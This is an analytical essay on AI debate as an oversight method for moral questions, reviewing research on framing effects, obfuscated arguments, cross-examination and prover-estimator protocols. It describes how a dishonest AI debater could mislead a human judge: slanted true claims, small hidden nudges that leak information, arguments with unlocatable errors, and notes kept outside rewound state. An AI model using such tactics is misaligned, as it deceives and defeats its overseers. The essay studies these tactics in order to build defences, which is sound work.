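Suppose the judge agrees that the extra years outweigh an equal chance when Alice describes the choice as throwing away 30 years of life, but disagrees when Bob describes it as telling a sick man that he never had a chance. Neither has said anything false. The end point therefore has no fixed answer for an honest debater to argue for. The path the judge saw reflects who worded the last question, so it is poor evidence about the other paths. A theorist could treat the two wordings as different questions, each with its own fixed answer. The mathematics would then hold,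 but the debaters would still choose which question to put to the judge.

A good opponent can also expose the trick by showing the judge both wordings side by side. Some judges would then settle on one answer for a reason they could defend, which is how debate is meant to work. Others would stay with whichever description moved them more.

Researchers can look for this problem without knowing the right answer. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still swinging at the end, the debate isn't working. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a simple mathematical model in which debaters can only reveal true facts, and the judge reasons correctly from each fact but has limited patience. They suggest comparing debates in which the debaters speak in opposite orders. If swapping the order moves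 the judge's final estimate of some quantity from 0.3 to 0.7, at least one of those estimates is off by at least 0.2, whatever the true value is.

Passing the test doesn't show that the judge is right. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, a claim is true only if 20 separate things are all true, and the judge gives each a 50% chance. All 20 are true, but the honest debater has time to demonstrate only five. The judge then gives the claim a 1 in 32,768 chance of being true, whoever speaks first. "Nothing outweighs Smith's promise to pay Jones" has this form, since it denies every possible excuse at once. The natural remedy is to let the honest debater assert all 20 and make the opponent name one that is false. Kovařík and Carey's simple model doesn't allow such sweeping claims, which they think are critical to whether debate succeeds.

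### Considerations that do not simply add up

Many judgments depend on combining a lot of evidence, but a debate follows one line of argument, which Irving and colleagues list among their worries. They reply that one debater can summarise how the evidence adds up, and the other can challenge any part of the summary. When an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, the debaters would also have to state their confidence in each, so that an opponent could attack a weak piece only if someone had overstated it. They say the procedure works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general.

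Kovařík and Carey's model supports the idea that the honest side should win. When each argument is independent evidence, it shifts the judge's belief by a fixed amount (in log-odds, a scale on which evidence adds). Each debater presents their strongest arguments, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge can stop early once the losing side has no argument strong enough to catch up. Kovařík and Carey think treating arguments as independent is often a reasonable approximation when someone lists pros and cons, for instance to choose a car.

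The weight of a moral consideration often depends on the other considerations in the case. Somebody's pleasure in an act usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure doesn't count in favour of torture. Giving a patient an equal chance at a drug matters less if the patient has already had three doses. A judge therefore can't check a debater's summary by checking each weight separately.

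The judge may also lack the concepts that an argument relies on. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Once the debaters have narrowed the dispute to a single inference, the judge may be able to see from its form that the conclusion follows, without knowing what the terms mean. They expect readers to feel uneasy about this. People constantly reason with concepts that nobody can formalise, as they concede, and "fair", "harm" and "consent" are such concepts.

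*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. That argument could fail in a related way if a debater defines the same term differently in different parts of a debate. For example, Bob could use "fair" to mean "giving everyone an equal chance" when he defends the coin toss, and "what nobody could reasonably complain about" when he argues that fairness comes before saving years. A judge who sees only one of those steps might accept it, and nobody would notice that the two steps rely on different meanings. Cross-examination is one possible defence.

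### Arguing that nobody can say

A debater should be able to win by admitting that a question is too hard. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward this admission if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Suppose the question is who would win a long game with perfect play, and the debate has a limit of 100 moves. Alice answers that the game would go on too long to tell. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable; otherwise, Alice was right.

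They apply this to the vacation question too. Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge can compare with some advantage of Alaska. In the drug case, a debater could say that years of life and equal chances can't be compared, and an opponent could reply with the patient who would gain one extra day. If the judge is sure that a day is not enough to outweigh equal chances, the judge is comparing the two, at least in an extreme case. There may still be no answer for 30 years, and no move limit settles whether there is one. If the opponent doesn't find a convincing comparison, there may be none, or the opponent may not have thought of it.

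Debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance wins too often. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if debaters kept giving up, but might not notice that a particular question had an answer which the opponent failed to defend. This is a real danger for moral questions, because "reasonable people disagree" is true of so many of them and sounds wise. In the hospital case, leaving the question open also means that neither patient gets the drug until somebody decides.

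### Strong judges and weak judges

All of this depends heavily on the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who is willing to correct a bias benefits when an opposing debater points it out. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look benefits from an honest debater's help. But if a judge welcomes whatever confirms a prejudice, debaters win by confirming it, and training will teach them to do so. Debate would therefore make judges better than they are alone if their ability is above some threshold, and worse if it is below.

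Pooling judges has a similar effect, as Irving and Askell note, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. People who grew up with the same prejudice don't make independent mistakes, so a larger panel wouldn't remove the prejudice.

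The threshold model is only an intuition, as Irving and Askell say. There might be a wide middle region instead of a sharp line, and the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Researchers can find out which side of the threshold a judge is on by scoring the verdicts on factual questions, but they can't do this for value questions, and a judge who judges chemistry debates well may be below the threshold on euthanasia. Irving and colleagues worry particularly about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. They suggest training judges, selecting better ones or taking majority votes and, if that isn't enough, working out which questions people can't judge reliably.

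### Human judgment as a black box

The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob can find the false half only if he knows the true counts, and counting the primes in a huge range could take more time than any computer has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that suitable rules remove this problem for a large class of questions. The honest debater needs to do little more work than answering the question without a debate would take, and still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow if the conclusion is very sensitive to small shifts in those judgments.

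This model of debate treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. The debaters predict its answers from what they have learned about people, and the judge's side queries it directly. The black box is also a reason to have two debaters. In classical theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of any true PSPACE claim, but that result can fail when the computation involves a black box, and competition between two provers compensates for this.

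Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan for the review excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment. One debater carries out the plan and, at each step that requires judgment, states how likely a person would be to agree. Suppose this debater excludes a study and puts the chance that a person would see a clear flaw at 75%. If the opponent objects, human raters answer that one question, and the first debater wins if close to 75% of them see a clear flaw.

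In the hospital case, the same rules would have Alice estimate what share of people think 30 extra years outweigh an equal chance, and she would win the point if her estimate was accurate. The debate would then accurately report what people think, which is useful but doesn't show that they are right. The guarantee also applies only when the full procedure, run on human answers, reaches the same verdict more than two thirds of the time. If the whole case depends on one such judgment and people split evenly over it, the debate has no verdict to reproduce.

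Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem removes the need to check an argument in full, but it requires an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time. This condition is easy to accept for a mathematical proof. Philosophers, however, have spent centuries checking the arguments for utilitarianism without agreeing on the result, so it is doubtful that such an argument exists for many value questions.

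They also leave open what happens when the black box gives wrong answers to some questions. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, but systematic human errors do not, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of their safety case. They limit the case to research questions about AI, partly because they expect less systematic bias there, and explicitly exclude questions involving value judgments. This detailed safety argument for debate, co-written by Irving, one of the method's inventors, therefore does not cover moral questions.

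Newer theory hasn't closed this gap. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still models human judgment as a function that gives each question a fixed yes or no. *How to Avoid Debate* uses one debater instead of two and allows for some wrong human answers, but in one of its two settings the final result must stay the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. A moral case built from many separate judgments might meet that condition, but a case that depends on whether 30 years outweigh an equal chance does not.

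### True claims, chosen to mislead

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many honest ways to win, and a debater can choose among them for reasons of its own. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, which is true, but uses only evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. Nobody asked about the cause, so the opponent has no reason to object.

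Holland and colleagues' theorems cover a narrower problem than this example suggests. They use Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules, under which a debater reports a probability at each step, and let the debater nudge every report slightly up or down depending on some hidden fact. If the nudges are small enough, they hardly affect the debater's chance of winning. But the information they carry about the hidden fact grows in proportion to the number of steps, until the record can reveal a substantial part of that fact. With the constants in the proof, each nudge has to stay below about 1 part in 2,400, so revealing that much takes a very long debate. Holland and colleagues measured how much information the record contains. They did not test whether a judge would notice it or come to believe anything false.

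The bridge example is closer to what could go wrong on a value question. Suppose giving the drug to the patient who would gain 40 years really is the better choice, and Alice wins. She might have argued that 30 years is a long time, or dwelt on how little an old man has to look forward to. Both arguments could persuade the judge of the right answer with true statements, but the second might leave the judge caring less about old people in general, and therefore judging the next debate about them less well.

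Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge a steady drift across many steps, even when no single step is far enough off to challenge. In their model, this works against the nudging strategy. An unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose nudges are large enough for the new check to catch wins less than 1% of the time. The judge's side has to do more checking, however. The check compares each reported probability with the rate at which people agree. To catch slanted framing in a moral debate, the opponent would need a similar record of how the judge responds to a neutral description of the case, and the debaters may well disagree about which description is neutral.

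## What does cross-examination add?

In debates that OpenAI ran in 2019, human debaters shifted the meanings of their words, as Bob could with "fair" in the hospital case (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). The team responded with cross-examination, a rule that lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

The debaters were people standing in for capable AI systems. One defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle and the other defended a clearly worse one, while the judge knew too little physics to tell which was correct unaided. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. They set the bar this high because a small statistical edge over a baseline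 would not have shown that honesty had the clear, systematic advantage they wanted.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. When an opponent asked what would happen if an iceberg's density varied, one debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Dishonest debaters also did well by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making individually true claims.

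The team changed the rules as they found these faults. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), list the faults and the remedies, including these:

| Fault | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|
| A debater dodges questions and steers away from weak points | Both sides state a few short claims and objections, and the next round covers only one disputed claim |
| Every claim is true but together they mislead | The debaters can argue about whether the claims, taken together, support the answer |
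| People disagree about what would make a claim "true" | The debate is about which of two answers is better |
| A word changes its meaning between rounds | Cross-examination |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the topic of the next round costs points |
| An overconfident debater usually looks right | Points depend on how accurate each side's probabilities are |

The last fault arises when, for example, the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest one says 99.99%. In the 98% of cases where the claim is true, the dishonest debater will look slightly better. The new scoring makes up for this by penalizing the dishonest debater heavily in the other 2%.

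Barnes and colleagues wanted physics puzzles with one clearly right answer for anyone who understood them. Several promising puzzles ran into trouble when the team prepared the dishonest side and found that it had a reasonable case. Most value questions would fail this test, so we could learn little about debates over values from success on the physics puzzles. Even for physics, the practical evidence is modest. The team says cross-examination seems to help, based on their own practice debates.

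### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination works as follows:

1. A debater picks something the opponent said earlier and writes a short question about it.
2. A copy of the opponent, saved just after that statement, answers. The copy has seen nothing that came later, so it doesn't know which part of its argument is under attack.
3. The debater can repeat the question, perhaps ten times. The copies can't communicate with one another.
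4. The debater shows the judge whichever answer is most useful.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up very little of the judge's time.

In one of Barnes and colleagues' examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, it contains only one. Without cross-examination, the debater can wait to see which half of the argument the opponent attacks and then choose the convenient meaning. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater, which has to choose a meaning before it knows which half the opponent will attack.

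Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters need a substitute, such as a teammate who has read the debate only up to the statement in question. With an AI system, a developer can restore a saved state. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* to check a single untrusted model, with no opponent. The checker rewinds the model to a point just after it did some work and asks about one detail, then rewinds again and asks about another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. Their test used a digit-recognition judge like the one in the 2018 pixel experiment. The checker consulted that judge about 76 times, even when checking a computation that consults it 67 million times.

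The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that rewinding doesn't erase, which is a practical concern now that AI agents often keep files and memories between sessions. The guarantee also covers only computations whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of the judgments changed.

*Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a simpler form of cross-examination that doesn't require rewinding. One model breaks another model's explanation into small statements, asks yes-or-no questions about them, and checks whether the replies fit the explanation.

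In theory, with debaters that have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. This class includes questions whose supporting proofs could be exponentially long and so impossible for anyone to read in full. Because a debater's copies can't coordinate, the debater effectively has to settle every detail of such a proof at the start. Barnes and colleagues worry that training could be unstable, because a debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, and the opponent is also a copy of the same model.

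### What counts as consent?

An invented example shows how this would work on a moral claim. A clinic wants to sell its patients' records to a drug company, with the names removed. Page nine of the admission form allows this, though hardly anyone reads that far. Alice argues:

1. The patients consented to the sale, because they signed the form.
2. A clinic doesn't wrong people by doing what they have consented to.
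3. So the sale doesn't wrong the patients.

If Bob objects to step 1 because hardly anyone read page nine, Alice can reply that consenting just means signing. If he objects to step 2 because burying a term in the small print can wrong the person who signs, she can reply that consent means knowing what you are agreeing to. Each reply sounds reasonable, and a judge who sees a round on only one step may not notice that the replies conflict.

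Bob therefore asks a copy of Alice, saved just after she stated the argument, whether a patient who signed without reading page nine has consented to the sale.

| The copies' answer | What Bob does |
|---|---|
| Yes | Attacks step 2, since signing an unread page may not make the sale acceptable |
| No | Attacks step 1, since most patients never consented |
| Yes from some, no from others | Shows the judge both answers |
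| Neither | Rephrases the question, and if that fails, shows the judge the evasion |

If the answer is no, or if it varies, the judge can see that the argument fails without having a view on selling medical records. If the answer is yes, the judge still has to decide whether an unread signature is enough. That is a moral question, but a much clearer one than before. None of this shows that the sale is wrong, since there may be a better argument for it.

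Treating contradictions as proof of dishonesty is riskier on value questions than in physics. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater caught in a lie should lose. Someone who understands a physics puzzle should give the same answer every time. But "consent" has borderline cases, and an honest Alice might first say that a patient who skimmed the form while in pain consented, then say the opposite. A judge who punishes every inconsistency will favour a debater who picks a crude definition and sticks to it. An honest debater can reduce this risk by saying at the start which cases are borderline.

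### Consistent answers from a bad premise

Suppose Alice stops relying on consent and argues instead that using people's information doesn't wrong them if they never find out. Bob asks whether the clinic could also sell the patients' names if they never learned of it, and whether a landlord may read a tenant's diary while the tenant is away. Every copy of Alice says yes to both questions. Alice never contradicts herself, because she accepts everything her premise implies.

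The questions are still useful because they show the judge how much the premise allows. Many judges would reject the premise after hearing about the diary, but they would do so because of their own moral response. A judge who finds the premise attractive could accept the diary case too, and cross-examination could then do nothing more to change that judge's mind.

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post thought this would be the usual situation, because people argue most about questions that divide whole worldviews. In the commenter's view, each worldview is nearly self-consistent because its wrong beliefs justify one another. I expect this overstates how consistent most people are.

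If AI debaters lose whenever they contradict themselves, training could teach them to hold consistent positions whether or not their premises are good.

### Errors that neither side can find

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows where the error is. But Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither side can locate.

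Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. When Alice miscounted the primes up to 100, Bob could identify the false half because he knew the true counts. Here the opponent has to guess at each split, and after many splits the claim that reaches the judge will almost certainly be true.

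Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would defeat debate. The honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them, so failing to point to one means little. But they constructed less conspicuous versions for all the physics questions they had been studying. To defend a false conclusion F with this kind of argument, a debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater then splits each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one of them is false.

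Honest arguments can also be this long, so a judge who distrusted every argument of this length would distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest physics arguments and reached about 30 statements in each before they were halfway through. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the final claims. An expert may also know the answer from experience that is hard to turn into steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that an argument may be short in a form an AI system can check, but far too long to write out in steps a person can check.

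Long philosophical arguments may be especially vulnerable to this problem. If a conclusion needs 20 independent premises and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are true, even though no single premise looks weak. In the physics debates, both sides knew that there was an error somewhere. On a value question, Bob may have only a strong sense that the conclusion is unacceptable, and Alice can reply that this sense is the prejudice her argument corrects. But many moral arguments are short. The one about Aunt Dahlia had two premises, and its weak point was easy to see. Barnes and Christiano's examples come from physics and mathematics, so it is unclear how often the problem would arise in ethics.

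### Making the other side find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscation with a form of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim.

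Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate there is off by about a hundredth. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's errors, and only if she correctly says whether his estimates are too high or too low, so hiding the error earns her almost nothing.

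Bob can't win by doubting everything. The rules compare his estimate for each claim with what his estimates for its parts imply, and later rounds carry larger rewards. An honest Alice who knows the answers can follow his worst estimate down until he either contradicts himself or disagrees with the human judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover can always secure a minimum reward if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Second, a prover who gives wrong answers earns less on average against an estimator with somewhat more computing power, even if her arguments are unstable. This second guarantee is an average over many questions, which is enough to reward honesty in training but doesn't make the verdict on any particular question reliable.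 The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 version corrects the error.

However, the rules also reject some correct arguments. If Alice can find only a delicate argument for a true conclusion, the rules reject it because they provide no way to distinguish it from an obfuscated argument.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) handles the same class of questions with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim for the next round or shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses.

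In the paper's main example, a claim counts as justified if most of the published studies on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 studies and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is unjustified, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of those studies at random. If she says that only 50 qualify, a single error could reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

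Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't need to know which ones are false. If he has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a false subclaim at each of three steps, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. Repeating the debate about 300 times would give him a 99% chance of catching one, whereas checking every branch would mean looking at nearly a million final claims.

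Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better on this class of questions if it treats human judgment as a black box.

### Would a moral argument qualify?

The new rules can handle a short deductive argument. Alice's argument about the clinic needs both of its premises, so if one is false, Bob has at least an even chance of picking it at random. But when every premise has to be true, the rules save no work, because catching an error takes about as many checks as going through all the premises. That is manageable with two premises, but with a long chain, either Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive or the judge's side has to do roughly as much checking as it would without the protocol.

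The savings come from arguments that can survive a few errors, such as the one about the 99 studies. If Alice listed a dozen moral considerations and most favoured the sale, her argument might still fail, because one serious objection might outweigh the other eleven. The October protocol also requires everyone to agree before the debate on how the answers to the subclaims determine the conclusion, but the dispute in the hospital case was about how to weigh years of life against equal chances. Alice could make that weighting a subclaim, but the judge would then have to decide it directly.

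Like the earlier theory, both protocols treat the judge's answers to the final questions as correct, so they would reproduce a widespread mistake about consent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a fallible human checker, but its guarantees depend on knowing how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. On a value question, nobody can measure the first rate without already knowing which claims are false.

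## How was debate to be tested on moral questions?

If nobody can work out from theory how often people accept bad moral arguments, researchers have to measure it. Irving and colleagues said in the May 2018 post announcing debate that it would be important to test the method on value-laden questions, with judges whose biases affect their answers.

The test available at the time was a picture game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. One player argues for the truth and the other lies. Both can say whatever they like, but each may reveal only one pixel, which can't be faked. If the honest player points out a cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green just above or below, and the liar has to keep inventing details until the two players disagree about a single pixel. In informal games,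 the honest player usually won.

Irving and colleagues conceded that someone could believe all this and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. The judge of the picture game doesn't care whether the animal is a cat, but the judge of a moral question often starts with a conviction, which may be wrong. Irving and colleagues asked whether people can be argued out of wrong moral sentiments. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased, then measuring the bias after one, two and three steps of debate. One step is an answer alone, two steps add an objection, and three add a reply to the objection. If debate corrects the judge, the bias should shrink as the number of steps increases.

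In MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* (2018), the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia suggested that AI debaters may need a solid grasp of human values before they can debate value-laden questions in a way that a person can follow, so the approach might put "the cart before the horse". But a debater only has to know what the judge cares about, as a good salesman often does without caring about it himself. This makes it more important to find out how well judges cope with a debater that knows their values but may not share them.

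### People in place of machines

Language models couldn't sustain a debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed using people as the two debaters and the judge. Models can now argue at length, but testing how well people judge still requires people. The experiments were meant to test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. If the debaters are beginners, honesty may win only because they haven't yet learned to lie well.

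Irving and Askell listed nine things they wanted from a task, the last two of them optional:

1. The experimenters know the true answer.
2. A false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the true one in advance.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A complete proof would be too long to fit into the debate.
5. The judge can check some facts.
6. Nothing in a debater's manner, such as tone of voice or a long pause, gives away the liar.
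7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters to produce reliable statistics.
8. The task involves a known bias.
9. The task is realistic, and comes from a field such as science, mathematics or ethics.

Researchers wanted to know the true answer to a test question because they couldn't otherwise tell whether the debate had found it. But debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, since developers who had one could train on it directly.

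In science, experimenters can test debate with questions that a physicist can answer and a layperson can't. Ethics has far fewer such questions. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing a child for fun is wrong, so no false answer is plausible. The question of whether it is wrong to eat meat has many plausible answers, but nobody can say which is true. A few questions fall in between, such as whether utilitarianism could ever require punishing an innocent person. A philosopher can answer that and a layperson may not know, but the question is about what a theory implies, so a judge could answer it correctly without giving up any of their moral prejudices.

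Irving and Askell recognised the conflict and expected reliable answers to be hardest to find on subjects where people disagree most. They suggested starting with artificial tasks, moving towards realistic ones, and running many experiments that each meet some of the requirements.

### Experts against a lay judge

The most realistic of the proposed designs has two experts debate a question from their own field in front of a layperson. The field could be science, law, ethics or even football. The experimenters choose a question on which the two experts, or the whole field, agree. They treat the agreed answer as true and have one expert argue against it.

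OpenAI staff tried this informally with theoretical computer science. One debate was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. Roughly, P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve quickly, and BPP contains those it can solve quickly if it can also flip coins. The debaters had little contact with the lay judge who was present, because they wanted a written transcript that wouldn't reveal the liar through tone or timing. The judge decided that the liar had won. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving, the honest debater, explained that the judge had misunderstood how he framed the question. Irving didn't realize this during the debate, so he spent it defending what looked like the harder case.

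In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of whether any setting of a circuit's N yes-or-no inputs makes its output "true". The liar said about N² steps would be enough, which is 10,000 for 100 inputs. The honest debater said the number of steps probably doubles with every few inputs added. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be a lie.

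At one point the judge admitted that much of the discussion was "over my head" and asked for a piece of evidence that would settle it. The liar had described an operation that takes some amount from one "amplitude" and adds the same amount to another. The honest debater quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1. Probabilities are the squares of amplitudes, so the liar's description and the quote can't both be right. For example, the squares of amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1, but moving 0.1 from the larger to the smaller makes both 0.7, and their squares add up to 0.98. A judge can check this arithmetic without understanding quantum mechanics.

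The judge picked the honest debater, and so did everyone who later read the transcript. Irving and Askell offered the debate as an illustration, not as data. The question has no proven answer, so "correct" meant what two well-informed people believed. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell said that people seemed to move in the right direction in these debates, but that there weren't enough data to be sure.

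The two debates also suggest that debaters need to know what the judge is thinking to correct a misunderstanding, but that the same knowledge helps a liar find the judge's prejudices. Irving thought, in the Future of Life Institute interview, that debaters in experiments should be told as much as possible about the judge. If debate is safe only when the debaters know little about the judge, he said, perhaps nobody should use it.

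An ethics version might start with two medical ethicists who agree that a doctor should respect a competent adult's refusal of a blood transfusion, even if the patient will die. A coin toss decides which of them must argue the opposite to the judge, a layperson who thinks doctors must always save lives. If the honest ethicist wins, the debate has persuaded the judge to accept the experts' opinion. But the quantum debate ended with a sentence that both sides had to accept. The ethicists can quote their profession's code of practice, and the judge can confirm the quotation without learning whether the code is right.

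Another problem is that human debaters may be worse at lying than AI systems. Irving and Askell note that most experts have practice only in telling the truth, with law, politics and philosophy as possible exceptions. People may also dislike lying. An AI system trained to win might have neither handicap, so debate could look safer than it is if honest debaters keep winning in experiments with people.

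### Gambles

Another design would use choices between bets, such as whether someone would rather have $2 for certain or a bet that pays $1 with a 40% chance and $3 otherwise. Irving and Askell pointed to work by Erev and colleagues, who had built a family of such bets that reproduces 14 known biases, so a computer could generate as many questions as the experiment needed. They also saw that a dishonest debater would have little to argue if a one-line calculation can prove the answer, as it can here by showing that the bet is worth $2.20 on average.

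The calculation isn't really a proof, though, since someone who takes the $2 may just dislike risk, and how much risk to accept is partly a question of values. It is easier to call a choice biased if the same person chooses differently when the experimenter only rewords the bet, because that test requires no view about which choice is right.

### Two résumés, one difference

The résumé design applies the same idea to a moral question. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés in 2001 and 2002. They randomly assigned names common among White Americans to half of the résumés and names common among Black Americans to the rest. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

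Irving and Askell proposed asking judges whether to call back a job applicant after a few steps of debate. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserves an interview, but most people agree that the applicant's name shouldn't affect the decision. They thought an argument based on the name might sound obviously racist once a debater had to state it, which might discourage some judges from discriminating. Irving said debate would fail if a debater won by subtly using the name to make the judge afraid of the applicant.

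Suppose researchers run this test with invented results. Each judge sees only one version of a résumé, since anyone who saw both would guess the test's purpose.

| Steps of debate | Called back, White name | Called back, Black name | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: an answer alone | 45% | 33% | 12 |
| Two: an objection added | 42% | 36% | 6 |
| Three: a reply added | 40% | 39% | 1 |

With 1,000 judges for each name, each gap would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the last one could easily be zero. The debate seems to have removed the bias. But half of these applicants were well qualified and half were not, and the table doesn't separate them. Here are the one-step figures again, followed by four ways in which the gap could have closed completely:

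| Judges' behaviour | Strong, White name | Strong, Black name | Weak, White name | Weak, Black name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step: biased by name | 60% | 48% | 30% | 18% |
| They look only at qualifications | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| They call back almost nobody | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| They can't tell strong from weak | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| They prefer weak candidates | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |

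All four pass the test, though only the judges who look at qualifications are judging well. A smaller gap shows that the verdicts have become more consistent in one respect, not that they are correct.

### How a gap closes for a bad reason

Some of these patterns occur in real data. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers treated White and Black names equally for about 88% of the advertisements, mostly because 83% led to no callbacks. For the 220 advertisements that led to any callback, employers treated the names equally in 63 cases, favoured White names in 111 and favoured Black names in 46.

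In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight AI services as résumé screeners. Several that looked relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant experience, so they had little basis for preferring anyone. A long, confusing debate might likewise leave a human judge with little basis for preferring either side.

Judges may also defer to the debaters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI systems that had racial preferences. Even when the AI was only moderately biased, people followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. If judges defer to debaters to that extent, a closing gap is evidence about the debaters, and the same judges might discriminate again if a debater argued for it.

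People also behave better when they know someone is watching. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment didn't know they were being studied, but debate judges would, as Irving and Askell acknowledge. A debater who says "ignore the name" more or less tells the judges what the researchers are measuring.

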